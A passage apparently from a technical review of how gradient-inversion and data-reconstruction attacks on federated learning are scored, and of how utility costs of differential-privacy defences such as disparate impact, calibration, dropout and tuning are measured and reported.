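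Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a neural network already trained on ordinary photographs. It adds up the weighted squared differences between the two images' features at several layers, so a lower score means greater similarity. The weights come from people's judgements about which of two distorted patches looks closer to an original.

Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two whole sets of images. A network turns each image into a list of features. One Gaussian distribution is then fitted to the features of the originals, with mean νₒ and covariance Σₒ, and another to those of the reconstructions, with νᵣ and Σᵣ:

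FID = ‖νₒ − νᵣ‖² + tr(Σₒ + Σᵣ − 2(Σₒ^½ Σᵣ Σₒ^½)^½)

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. The formula does not compare each reconstruction with its own original. An attack that returned invented faces with the right mix of ages and poses would get a good FID without recovering anyone's face.

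Some researchers score only the part of the image that matters, and some add measures other than image similarity. *LightSplit* concerns split learning, in which a client runs the first layers of a network and sends their outputs to a server. Some of its test images are small objects on a black background, where matching black pixels would raise the score of a failed reconstruction, so it also reports scores for the foreground alone. *PrivHAR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of videos in which the people are scrambled, computes SSIM only inside the box around the person and also reports the share of faces that a face detector can no longer find. *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attacks agents that learn to navigate. Besides the usual image scores, it reports how often the attacker correctly infers the agent's movements,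 which may be more sensitive than the images.

### Do people agree with the scores?

Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, compared the scores with human judgement. They used three datasets of everyday objects (CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 and Imagenette), one of celebrity faces (CelebA) and one of dog breeds (Stanford Dogs). They trained 14 classifiers on each dataset and count these as 14 architectures, but the classifiers use five basic network designs, varied by training methods such as data augmentation, noisy gradients and pruning. They attacked every classifier with Geiping and colleagues' gradient inversion method, and also tried three other attacks on CIFAR-100.

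Five people then judged each reconstruction, and the majority answer was used. For objects, the annotators chose a class from a shortlist of 20 or answered "none". For faces and dogs, they saw the original beside the reconstruction and said whether both showed the same person or breed. Sun and colleagues mixed in mismatched pairs to guard against annotators who tend to say yes. They collected judgements on 600 reconstructions per model for CIFAR-100, 700 for Caltech-101 and 100 for each of the other datasets.

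Sun and colleagues ranked the 14 models by the share of images that annotators recognised, then used Kendall's tau to compare this human privacy ranking with the ranking from each score. Tau is the share of the 91 model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On CIFAR-100, tau was 0.29 for SSIM, 0.40 for LPIPS and 0.56 for FID. A tau of 0.29 means that the SSIM and human rankings differed on which model leaked more in roughly a third of the pairs.

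The results below cover all five datasets. They omit signs because a low LPIPS or FID means more similarity. SemSim is Sun and colleagues' own score.

| Dataset | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | FID | SemSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Caltech-101 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Imagenette | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| CelebA | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
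| Stanford Dogs | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

None of the four standard scores is reliably the best. FID leads them on CIFAR-100 but is nearly useless on faces. Each tau is computed from only 14 models, so small differences in the table mean little. Taus for a score unrelated to human judgement would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.2. SemSim's advantage is more convincing because it appears on every dataset. On CIFAR-100 it also held under the three other attacks, where SemSim's tau was 0.73 to 0.75 and no standard score exceeded 0.54.

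SemSim is a neural network trained on the annotators' answers. Each training example consists of an original x, a reconstruction x⁺ that people recognised and another, x⁻, that they did not. With d for the distance between two images' features, training minimises

max(d(x, x⁺) − d(x, x⁻) + α, 0)

Training SemSim moves recognisable reconstructions closer to the original in feature space and unrecognisable ones further away, until their distances from the original differ by at least α. The SemSim score of a new reconstruction is its feature distance from the original, and a low score means a high risk. For the table, Sun and colleagues tested SemSim on each dataset after training it on the other four.

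SemSim needs human labels, although training on 50 original images with 14 reconstructions each was enough for it to outperform PSNR and FID on CIFAR-100. Sun and colleagues expect it to do worse on images very unlike its training data. They also acknowledge that leakage is a matter of degree, while their labels only record whether people recognised an image.

Recognition by annotators is also a limited measure of privacy harm. On the object datasets, an annotator who correctly says "chair" has shown only that the image reveals its label, which the attacker can often work out from the gradient anyway. The face dataset comes closer to measuring a privacy harm, because the annotators had to match a person.

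### Replacing the scores with a judge

Later researchers have mostly moved towards scores that depend on what an image shows. *DRAG* (2025), an attack guided by a diffusion model, uses LPIPS, multi-scale SSIM and the similarity of features from a large vision network instead of MSE and PSNR. *Enabling Privacy-Aware AI-Based Ergonomic Analysis* (2025) uses SemSim as its main privacy score for videos of factory workers whose bodies have been obscured. These videos are not reconstructions from gradients, so applying SemSim to them may involve the kind of change in data that Sun and colleagues warned about.

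Another way to score reconstructions is to measure how often a classifier names their objects correctly. When Sun and colleagues did this for CIFAR-100 reconstructions using a classifier with 82% accuracy, its success rate tracked human judgement almost as well as SemSim did, with a tau of 0.70. With a classifier of 65% accuracy, tau was only 0.50.

But a classifier can be fooled. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) showed this for a related attack, model inversion, in which the attacker has the finished model and searches for an image that it confidently identifies as, say, person 17. The usual test is whether a second classifier, trained on the same private photographs, also identifies the image as person 17. In one set-up, the second classifier accepted 89% of the attack images that did not look like their targets, but fewer than 1% of ordinary photographs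 of strangers paired with random identities. The search had found patterns that both classifiers recognised as the target, even though the images did not show that person.

Ho and colleagues replaced the second classifier with Gemini 2.0, Google's general model for images and text. They showed it the reconstruction beside four real photographs and asked whether the person was the same. When tested on pairs of real photographs, it accepted 94% of true matches and 4% of false ones. ChatGPT-5, from OpenAI, was unsuitable as a judge because it refused most of the face comparisons. Under the new test, the success rate of one attack fell from 91% to 28%, and none of the 27 set-ups exceeded 80%. *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (2025) reports attack success as measured by a classifier, a multimodal model and human judges.

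These percentages do not carry over to gradient inversion, where the attacker matches a gradient instead of a class. But a reconstruction may still score too high if the network judging it resembles the network under attack. Carletti and colleagues describe the opposite error in gradient inversion, saying that traditional similarity scores often underestimate the risk from approximate reconstructions. They list better privacy scores among the field's open problems.

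### Scoring a whole dataset

An attack on a batch returns many images in no particular order, so an evaluator must decide which original to compare each one with. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tried to set standard rules for evaluating these attacks. They require an attacker to return exactly as many images as the target dataset holds. Without this limit, an attacker could return every possible combination of pixels, which would include the training data but reveal nothing about it. The attacker may generate extra images and keep the best, but may not use the originals to choose them.

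Wen and colleagues call a reconstruction exact if its distance from the target dataset, under a chosen score, is zero, and approximate if the distance is at most a tolerance ε (unrelated to the privacy budget). They combine two kinds of distance. They use FID for the dataset as a whole. For single images, they find the closest original to each reconstruction, average those distances, and report the coverage, the share of originals that are closest to at least one reconstruction. If an attack returns 100 near-copies of the same training image, its average distance is tiny, but its coverage of a 100-image dataset is 1%.

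One evaluation covered ten attacks, most of which work from the finished model. The scores were often inconsistent with each other and with how the images looked. Against a face classifier trained on 20,000 images, reconstructions from all ten attacks had a PSNR between 9 and 14.3 dB, which is roughly what a flat image would get. DeepDream, one of the attacks that performed poorly on faces, had the highest SSIM, at 0.35. Three attacks that use image generators produced the best-looking faces, but their SSIM was about 0.16. The attack of Zhu and colleagues, the only one that works from gradients, had a coverage of 2% by PSNR, so almost all its reconstructions were closest to the same few originals.

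Wen and colleagues then used memorisation as an independent check. They define the memorisation of a training example as

Pr[the model classifies x correctly | x was in the training set] − Pr[the model classifies x correctly | x was left out]

A model that gets an example right only after training on it must have stored something specific to that example. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 faces, average memorisation fell from 1.0 to 0.3, so reconstruction should have become harder. But for Revealer, one of the three generator-based attacks, FID improved from 117 to 93 and SSIM also improved, suggesting that reconstruction had become easier.

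Wen and colleagues next asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which of six reconstructions, one from each size of training set, looked most like the original face. For Revealer, it chose the one from the smallest training set 34% of the time and the one from the largest 5% of the time. Random choice would give 17% for each. The decline was uneven, and the second-best results often came from middling sizes. GPT-4o's choices still broadly tracked memorisation, whereas FID and SSIM moved in the opposite direction. They conclude that the standard scores can separate a good attack from a hopeless one but are unreliable when the differences are subtle.

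### What would the attacker have guessed anyway?

A better judge of similarity cannot tell whether a resemblance came from the update or from the image generator's prior. The generator can produce a face that uses no information from the update but matches the victim's apparent age, pose and lighting by chance. *Exploring User-level Gradient Inversion with a Diffusion Prior* (2024) found that most failed reconstructions went wrong near the end of the process, probably because the diffusion model was inventing detail.

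The prior matters more as the update carries less information. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) studies clients that train only a small set of added weights, a method known as LoRA. If the server sees fewer gradient values than the image has pixels, many different images can fit the same update, and a generator picks a realistic one. The paper presents this as an advantage for the attacker. It does help the attacker, but it also means that more of the finished picture comes from the generator.

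To measure what the victim's update contributed, a researcher can score the same attacker without it. The researcher draws random images from the generator, or runs the whole attack on an unrelated client's update, and compares the results with the victim's original. The update's contribution is the real attack's score minus this prior-only score. Chest X-rays, for example, look much alike. If another patient's X-ray has an SSIM of 0.60 with the victim's and the attack achieves 0.65, the update added 0.05, although 0.65 alone looks like a serious leak.

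The baseline also changes how to read a trade-off curve. As a defence gets stronger, a generative attack's score should level off at the prior-only score, which may be well above the score for random noise. At that point the update no longer helps this attack, and adding more noise only lowers accuracy.

Image identifiability precision, one of the alternative scores that Shi and colleagues survey, is the fraction of reconstructions whose closest real image, compared by features, is the true original. With 256 candidates, a prior that produces plausible but unrelated images should succeed about once in 256 attempts, which gives the score a baseline. The score could still miss a leak, because a reconstruction could reveal a person's disease and yet lie closer to another patient's scan.

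In one of two checks on whether attacks only fill in plausible images, Wen and colleagues replaced the attacker's auxiliary data with a different dataset of the same type, such as other faces. The generator-based attacks got moderately worse, which they took as evidence that these attacks do more than copy the auxiliary data. This evidence is fairly weak, since a generator trained on other faces still produces faces.

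In their second test, they planted a black square in the corner of some training images. Two of the attacks, Revealer and DeepInversion, reproduced the square clearly. A generator trained on normal faces would not normally draw one, so if the attacker's own data lacked the square, it must have come from the model. Another attack never reproduced the square, even when the attacker's own data included it.

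A strong prior is realistic when the attacker is another participant. *Beyond Gradients* (Usynin, Rueckert and Kaissis, 2022) lets the attacker use its own images of the same class, for instance one hospital's scans against another's. The search matched both the gradient and the network's response to the attacker's images. This produced better reconstructions than matching the gradient alone, and revealed attributes such as age or gender even when the picture was incomplete. Such a result should be compared with guessing. If 80% of a clinic's patients are women, an attacker who always says "woman" is right 80% of the time, whether or not the patient's data was used in training. Formal bounds on reconstruction error start from the same kind of baseline.

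### Scores for text

Text offers a stricter test than images because a word is either right or wrong. *DAGER* (2024) exploits this by testing candidate words against a language model's gradients, and recovers batches of up to 128 sequences exactly. When recovery is incomplete, researchers usually measure word overlap. BLEU is the share of the reconstruction's one- to four-word sequences that also occur in the original, with a penalty for short outputs. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 measure the overlap of single words and of neighbouring pairs.

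ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appear in the same order in both the reconstruction and the original, though not necessarily side by side. The length of this sequence divided by the length of the reconstruction gives the precision P, and divided by the length of the original gives the recall R. The score is 2PR/(P + R).

*Empirical Calibration and Metric Differential Privacy in Language Models* (2025) gives an example of leakage that ROUGE-L misses. The original is "who has seen my snorkel?", and the attack returns "whokel scene has mynorkel?". The only whole word in common is "has", so precision is 1/4, recall is 1/5 and the score is 0.22. A reader can still guess most of the sentence. Another reconstruction in the paper has the same score but is a jumble that reveals only a few words. ROUGE-L also gives "the" and "snorkel" equal weight.

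In medical records, a few words can carry most of the sensitive information. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* (Parampottupadam, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) simulated six hospitals training a small language model together without defences. A malicious server added a layer that separated the words in a batch, much as the brightness thresholds described earlier separate images. The server recovered 31% to 44% of sentences exactly.

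A medical language model also extracted 1,440 clinical terms from 100 original discharge summaries, and only 9% to 18% of these appeared in the reconstructions. The result depended on the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces. The tokenizer built for radiology reports leaked the most terms, probably because it keeps many medical words whole. In one letter, the attack using the worst-performing tokenizer recovered nearly all of the clinic's polite phrases but not the word "hernia".

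The two percentages measure different things. The term list is a vocabulary, so a reconstruction gets credit for "cirrhosis" even if the word belongs to a different patient. The sentence count can overstate leakage because discharge letters reuse many sentences, and a language model trained on other hospitals' letters could write some of them without seeing any update. Text therefore needs a prior-only baseline as much as images do.

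*FedSpy-LLM* (2026) adds a score for how well the attack recovers entities such as names and clinical concepts, since word overlap can miss these. Parampottupadam and colleagues considered scores that compare meaning but left them out of their main results, because such scores give credit for paraphrases, which are not literal leaks. This choice is debatable, since an attacker who recovers "has HIV" from a record that says "HIV positive" has still learned the patient's diagnosis.

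### Tables, where nobody can judge by eye

*TabLeak* (Vero, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) introduced an attack on tabular data and a way to score it. The accuracy score is the share of a record's features that the attack gets right. A category such as occupation must match exactly, while a number such as age must fall within a set tolerance of the true value. If the attack gets a customer's sex, occupation and age right but the marital status and income wrong, the accuracy is 3/5, or 60%.

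Random guessing can score almost as well as an attack. Vero and colleagues tested a baseline that ignored the update and drew each feature at random according to how common its values are. On a dataset of US census records in batches of 32, it got 58.0% of features right. The attack of Zhu and colleagues got 60.8%, that of Geiping and colleagues 66.6% and TabLeak 79.3%. The attack of Zhu and colleagues was therefore only 2.8 percentage points better than guessing, though its accuracy would look alarming without the baseline. The baseline also rises with batch size, from 53.9% for 8 records to 61.2% for 128, probably because each guess has more real records it could match by chance. At 128 records, the attack of Geiping and colleagues did worse than guessing, at 59.5%.

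The prior-only baseline also shows when a defence has removed the attack's advantage over guessing. When clients added Gaussian noise of scale 0.01 to their gradients, TabLeak's accuracy fell to 58.0%, the same as guessing. Ten times as much noise cut it to 41.3%. Scores below the baseline show that the attack has broken down, and they should not count as additional privacy, because an attacker could ignore the update and still be right 58% of the time by guessing.

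A real attacker cannot calculate any of these scores, because they all require the original data. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) notes that, for text, the attacker can only infer success from how closely the gradients match. An attack that reconstructs 10% of records correctly may be of little use if the attacker can't tell which ones.

Vero and colleagues addressed this by running the attack many times from different random starts and checking where the results agreed. They measured disagreement by entropy, scaled so that 0 means every run gave the same value and 1 means the runs were spread evenly over all possible values. If nine of ten runs return "male" and one returns "female", the entropy is 0.47.

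In batches of 128, TabLeak correctly reconstructed about 71% of all features and about 94% of the quarter with the lowest entropy. An attacker can therefore pick out a reliable part of a mediocre reconstruction. But part of that 94% may again be guesswork. About nine in ten people in this dataset come from the United States, so repeated runs could agree on that answer and be correct even if the update revealed little. A fair baseline would measure the accuracy of guessing on the same features that the attacker selected.

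### An attack that checks its own results

Agreement between runs only suggests that a reconstruction is correct, whereas the attack by Diana and colleagues comes with a proof. As in the brightness attack described earlier, a malicious server uses thresholds and subtraction to divide the batch into slices. Division then recovers a record exactly if it is alone in its slice, and returns a blend if the slice holds two.

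To tell the two cases apart, the server measures the slice again in the next round, with an additional threshold inside it and new random weights in the last layer. The new weights change how strongly each record counts. Suppose a slice holds the records (0.2, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.1) from the earlier two-pixel example. In one round they count 0.5 and 0.3, and the division gives (0.425, 0.6). In the next they count 0.4 and 0.6, and if the new threshold has not separated them, the division gives (0.56, 0.42). The change shows that the result is a blend, because a single record gives the same result however strongly it counts.

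The general test checks whether the old slice's gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the new, narrower slices. If it is, each non-empty slice holds exactly one record, and the server can stop cutting there. Diana and colleagues prove that the test is correct with probability 1 if the records in the slice are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others) and the loss meets a mild technical condition.

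Against a client with 2,048 records from a census dataset of incomes, the attack recovered every record within 11 rounds and had verified them by the twelfth, with no false records along the way. An earlier attack by the same group keeps cutting each occupied slice until it reaches a preset width. After four rounds it had nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 blends of records, and the attacker couldn't tell which were which. Even with the ideal width, which a real attacker would not know, it needed 20 rounds to recover everything. With the width set too large, about 8% of its output stayed wrong however long it ran.

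This suggests another score, the number of records that an attacker can prove it has recovered. It needs no similarity threshold or human judge, and the prior hardly matters, because the attacker knows only the range of each feature. But it applies only when a malicious server sees the client's own update and the model begins with a fully connected ReLU layer. In the main experiments, each client also computed one gradient over all its data. A defence that reduces this score to zero may still let an attacker recover approximate copies or a few sensitive features, or make a good guess at someone's diagnosis.

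## What counts as utility, and which costs go unreported?

A trade-off curve plots a privacy score against utility, usually measured by a single number, the shared model's accuracy on test images. The images often come from a benchmark such as CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in each of its ten classes. In data held by hospitals, banks and phones, some classes and some people are rare, so accuracy can stay high while the model fails completely on the rare cases.

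### When accuracy hides a failure

Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a skin lesion that needs immediate treatment. A model that always answers "no treatment" is right about the other 800, so its accuracy is 80%. Matthews' correlation coefficient (MCC) gives the same model a score of zero. It uses all four counts from a yes-or-no test, the true and false positives (TP, FP) and the true and false negatives (TN, FN):

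MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect model and about 0 for random answers. If 200 of 1,000 patients are urgent, a model that finds 100 of them and raises 50 false alarms has an accuracy of 85% and an MCC of 0.49. A model that labels every patient as not urgent has an accuracy of 80%, only five points lower.

Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, chose MCC for this reason. They sorted 10,015 photographs of skin lesions into urgent and non-urgent, with 20% urgent. Under a strict privacy budget (ε = 1), MCC fell from 51.7% to 15.6%. Among 1,000 patients, 200 of them urgent, a model that finds only 20 of the urgent patients and raises 20 false alarms has about that MCC, yet its accuracy is 80%.

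More classes make the problem worse. If a class makes up 1% of the test data, a defence can cause the model to misclassify every example in it while lowering accuracy by at most one point. Differences of that size also arise by chance, since the MCC of Ziller and colleagues' undefended model for a 165-class dataset had a standard deviation of 1.9 points over five training runs.

In the same study, a network outlined livers and liver tumours on CT scans. The Dice score measures how well two outlines overlap, from 0% to 100%. At ε = 8, the score fell from 91.6% to 74.7% for the liver and from 28.4% to 3.0% for the tumour. The tumour takes up a tiny part of each scan, so the share of correctly labelled points would hardly change if the network missed it.

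### Ranking, alarms and confidence

*A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025) shows how much the apparent cost of privacy depends on the score. It simulates a federation from 466,351 hospital admissions, with five care units as the clients. About 2% of the patients died in hospital, so a model that always predicts survival is 98% accurate. The best undefended model was far more useful than that, but less accurate. Adding example-level DP-SGD changed its scores as follows:

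| Measure | Undefended | With DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| AUC-ROC | 0.898 | 0.896 |
| AUC-PR | 0.255 | 0.215 |
| F1 | 0.295 | 0.230 |
| Accuracy | 0.958 | 0.910 |
| Precision | 0.221 | 0.139 |
| Recall | 0.443 | 0.674 |
| Training time | 486 s | 2,012 s |

AUC-ROC is the probability that the model predicts a higher risk for a patient who died than for a patient who survived. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of deaths the model flagged. F1 combines precision and recall at one alarm threshold, while AUC-PR averages precision over all levels of recall.

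In 10,000 admissions with 198 deaths, the undefended model would raise about 400 alarms and catch 88 of the deaths. The private model would raise about 960 and catch 133. The hospital could also have caught more deaths with the undefended model by lowering its threshold, so it is fairer to compare how many false alarms each model raises at the same recall. AUC-PR, which fell by 16%, comes closer to measuring this. AUC-ROC barely moved because it measures false alarms as a share of the 9,802 survivors, and 500 more false alarms are only about 5% of that group. The comparison rests on a single run, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

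The private model's risk estimates may also be wrong even when it ranks patients well. If it gives 100 patients a risk of 30% and only ten of them die, it is badly calibrated. Expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and actual frequency, weighted by group size. *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners* (2022) traces much of this error to per-example clipping. In one test, the researchers stopped training the undefended model early, so that it was at most 1% more accurate than the private one. The private model was still worse calibrated, so similar accuracy does not imply similar calibration.

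### Why rare groups lose more

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, were the first to show that DP-SGD reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. They trained a small network to classify handwritten digits, with only 500 training images of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit. Without DP-SGD, the network classified 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s correctly. With DP-SGD at ε = 6.2, it classified 77% of 8s and 98% of 2s correctly. Since 8s make up about a tenth of the test images, their 20-point loss lowers overall accuracy by only two points.

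The cause is the combined effect of clipping and noise. A random batch of 256 images contains two or three 8s and about 28 of each other digit. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient for the 8s had a length of 12, compared with less than 3 for common digits. The large errors on the 8s therefore partly made up for their small number, since they contributed about 2.3 × 12 = 28 to the sum and a common digit contributed at most 28 × 3 = 84.

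Clipping every gradient to length 1 limits the contribution of the 8s to at most 2.3 and that of a common digit to at most 28. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 in every direction, about a third of the limit for the 8s but only a thirty-fifth of the limit for a common digit. With only clipping or only noise, accuracy on the 8s was still 93%. With both, the gradients for the 8s still had lengths over 100 after 60 passes through the data, so the network was making large errors that it could correct only in tiny, noisy steps.

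Clipping can also turn the step in the wrong direction, as in the earlier example with one weight. If the example with the large gradient comes from a rare group, the step makes the model worse for that group. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022) treats this change of direction as the main cause of disparate impact. It also defines a group's privacy cost as the accuracy the group loses when training becomes private. The privacy cost gap is the difference between two groups' costs, which is 19 points for the 8s and 2s.

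Rarity is only one reason a group can lose more accuracy under differential privacy. In *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), a rare class lost 68 points of accuracy while common classes lost 7. But in two datasets about people, the minority group did not always lose more. A large group can lose more if its data are harder to learn, because hard examples also produce large gradients.

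Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, re-examined whether DP-SGD widens performance gaps between groups, using six datasets at ε = 5. The accuracy gap widened significantly on four datasets, and the AUC-ROC gap also widened on four, but not the same four. On census income data, for example, DP-SGD widened the accuracy gap between men and women but not the AUC-ROC gap. An earlier team had suggested that tuning the private model separately, instead of reusing settings that suit the undefended one, mostly removes the problem. Demelius and colleagues found that separate tuning always improved overall performance, but removed the extra accuracy gap on only one of the four datasets.

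Federated experiments also show performance falling more for some groups than others. *Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2025), a study of hypertension prediction, reports that at low ε the F1 score fell more for people without the condition than for people with it.

### Clients with unlike data

In a federation, average accuracy can also mislead because each client has its own mix of data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a next-word predictor on posts by 80,000 Reddit users. The private and undefended models both reached about 18% accuracy, although the private one needed two to three times as much training. The private model did worse for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words and much better for users with tiny ones. It had learned to predict very common words, which make up most of the correct answers in any text.

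Utility can also be measured by whether the shared model is better than one a client could train alone. Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation*, found that 9% of Reddit users were better off alone when the federation had no defence, and 21% when it used clipping and noise. Those users had lost their main reason to take part. The noise multiplier works out at about 0.07, so the losses appeared even with almost no formal privacy guarantee.

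Yu and colleagues then let each user adapt the shared model to their own posts, for instance by training it a little further. This raised the private model's average accuracy by 2.12 points, more than the 1.42 points lost to privacy. But adaptation also raised the undefended model's accuracy by 2.32 points, leaving the private model about 1.6 points behind, so personalisation did not narrow the gap. A paper that compares a personalised private model with an ordinary undefended one therefore hides the accuracy lost to privacy.

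Researchers who report results by client often give the average accuracy, the lowest client's accuracy and the gap between them, as *When More Parameters Hurt* (2026) does. They compute a client's accuracy in different ways. Suppose a client has 90 cat pictures and 10 dog pictures, and the model recognises 95% of cats and 40% of dogs. Yu and colleagues weight each class by its share of the client's data, which gives 89.5%. *When More Parameters Hurt* uses a balanced test set limited to the classes the client has, which would give 67.5%.

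The worst client's score can also be mostly due to chance if that client has little test data. In the mortality study, the labour and delivery unit had one death in 20,337 admissions, so no ranking score could be calculated there. *CRAFT* (2026) instead reports the average of the worst-served 10% of clients, which is steadier when there are many clients. But with five hospitals, a reader needs all five results. The emergency department supplied 80% of the admissions in the mortality study, so the undefended model's pooled AUC-ROC of 0.898 mostly reflects its score of 0.902 there. Its score in the general medicine unit was 0.809.

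A small gap between clients can mean that they all do badly. In an experiment on recognising people's activities, *FinP* (2025) reports that DP training with ε = 32 cut accuracy by 34.7%. The clients' losses ended up close together because they were all high. Evaluations therefore need to report accuracy levels alongside the gap.

### Rounds, computing and network traffic

Under differential privacy, each training round uses up part of the privacy budget. With ε = 2 and a sampling rate of 5% for training examples, *FedFDP* (2024) allows 6 rounds at a noise multiplier of 1 and 708 at a multiplier of 3. More noise makes each round less effective but allows many more rounds, so two defences with the same final accuracy may differ a hundredfold in the computing time and data traffic they require from a phone.

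DP-SGD is also slower per step, because the client has to compute and clip a separate gradient for every example. In the mortality study, training took 4.1 times as long. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov needed 3.5 hours for each pass through a set of wildlife photographs, compared with about 16 minutes without privacy. After a few short trials, they had time for only one full private run, which affected the accuracy they could report.

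Cryptographic protection adds communication and computing overhead. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) describes a system in which each client splits its update into shares and sends them to several servers. With three shares, a client training the 11.2-million-parameter model would upload about 134 MB per round instead of 45 MB. The sharing accounts for only 8% of the client's computing, and nearly all the rest is DP processing, mainly clipping. By contrast, Jiang, Wang and Chen (2022), in *Taming Client Dropout and Improving Efficiency for Distributed Differential Privacy*, found that secure aggregation took 86% to 91% of the time for a training round. They used a protocol in which clients exchange masks, and measured the whole round, including communication. Overhead figures are therefore hard to interpret without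 knowing which work they include.

Overheads can also differ between clients. In *DisAgg*, a small group of clients adds up everyone else's updates, and the traffic for each member of that group grows with the total number of clients. An average per client would not show the load on these members.

### Clients that drop out

Phones lose their connection or run low on battery in the middle of a round. In distributed DP this weakens privacy, because the sum lacks the noise that the missing clients would have added. If 4 of 16 clients drop out, the sum has only 75% of the planned noise variance, and that round uses a third more of the ρ budget than planned.

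Jiang and colleagues simulated client dropout using availability records from real phones. A training run planned for ε = 6 ended at 8.6. Stopping when the privacy budget ran out kept ε within 6, but the model was 19% to 29% worse than one trained without privacy. Clients can add extra noise in advance, but this requires guessing how many will drop out. A guess of 50% worked well on CIFAR-10 but reduced utility by 16% on CIFAR-100.

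In their solution, clients add more noise than needed, in separate pieces. Once the server knows which clients have finished, the remaining clients send it the short seeds that generated the surplus pieces, and the server subtracts those pieces. An evaluation in which every client always responds measures none of these costs.

### Tuning uses up privacy too

Developers usually choose settings such as the learning rate, batch size and clipping threshold by training many models and keeping the best. The choice depends on the data, so it can reveal something about them. Demelius and colleagues tried up to 384 settings for each private model, and their stated ε = 5 does not include the privacy loss from this search. They disclose this, but *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) notes that researchers often ignore this loss altogether.

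If a federation trains 16 candidate models and the server sees all of them, each model can use only a sixteenth of the ρ budget, so the noise multiplier must be four times as large. Some methods for central training lose less privacy by running a random number of trials and releasing only the best. Known bounds put their privacy loss at around three times that of a single run. Liebenow, Peinemann and Mohammadi (2025) point out in *DP-HYPE* that these methods assume an attacker who sees only the final choice, whereas a federated server sees every trial. In their alternative, each client tests the settings on its own data and votes, and the server receives only a noisy total. The privacy loss does not depend on the number of settings, but the method needs clients with broadly similar data and enough computing power to train alone.

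It is less clear how much information tuning leaks in practice. Demelius and colleagues cite experiments that found hardly any leakage when the attacker had no control over the validation process, but the formal guarantee must still cover the worst case.

Even scoring candidate hyperparameter settings is difficult to do privately. In *On Noisy Evaluation in Federated Hyperparameter Tuning*, Kuo, Thaker and colleagues (2022) had clients report each candidate's accuracy and added noise to the average. With 16 candidates, 100 clients and ε = 1, the noise is typically 16 percentage points, far more than the difference between two good settings. When they sampled fewer than 1% of clients at ε = 1, tuning worked about as well as choosing settings at random. Tuning on a similar public dataset often did better. A real federation may therefore be unable to match an accuracy figure that developers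 reached by tuning freely on the clients' data.

### The choice of undefended model

The accuracy lost to a defence is the difference in accuracy between a model without it and a model with it, so a weak undefended model makes the loss look small. For example, an old, small network might reach 70% accuracy without a defence and 68% with it, a reported loss of two points. If a current network reaches 95% without the same defence and 80% with it, someone who uses the defence today would lose 15 points.

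The starting weights matter as well. *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026) compares private training from three sets of weights at an ε of about 8, using AUC-ROC in percent:

| Weights first trained on | Undefended | Private | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (everyday photographs) | 88.8 | 76.6 | 12.2 |
| DINOv3 (a general vision model) | 89.5 | 77.4 | 12.1 |
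| MIMIC (hospital data) | 90.0 | 85.8 | 4.2 |

The undefended models perform almost equally well, but the apparent accuracy loss from adding privacy varies threefold. The defence looks best when training starts from the hospital weights, but the stated ε does not cover the patients whose data was used to produce those weights. Ziller and colleagues declined to pretrain on medical data for this reason.

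They also searched separately for the best network with and without privacy. On their largest dataset, the private model had 9 layers and the undefended one had 40. This is fairer than using one design for both, but they considered only designs known to suit private training, so a stronger undefended model might exist.

### What a fair report would contain

*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) recommends reporting the privacy parameters, the definition of neighbouring datasets behind them, and performance for each site and subgroup. For the hospital federation, this means reporting a separate ε for each care unit, its AUC-PR and calibration with and without the defence, and the number of deaths each score is based on. With the same noise, ε was 1.2 for the emergency department and 9.1 for the labour and delivery unit, because random sampling protects small datasets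 less.

An evaluation should compare the defended model with the best undefended federated model, a model each client could train alone and, where possible, one trained on pooled data. Developers should tune each model separately, repeat the training with several random seeds, and state how many settings they tried and whether ε accounts for the privacy loss from that search. They should also report the number of rounds, computing time, and upload and download traffic per client, measured with a realistic share of clients dropping out.

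## What do published comparisons of defences show?

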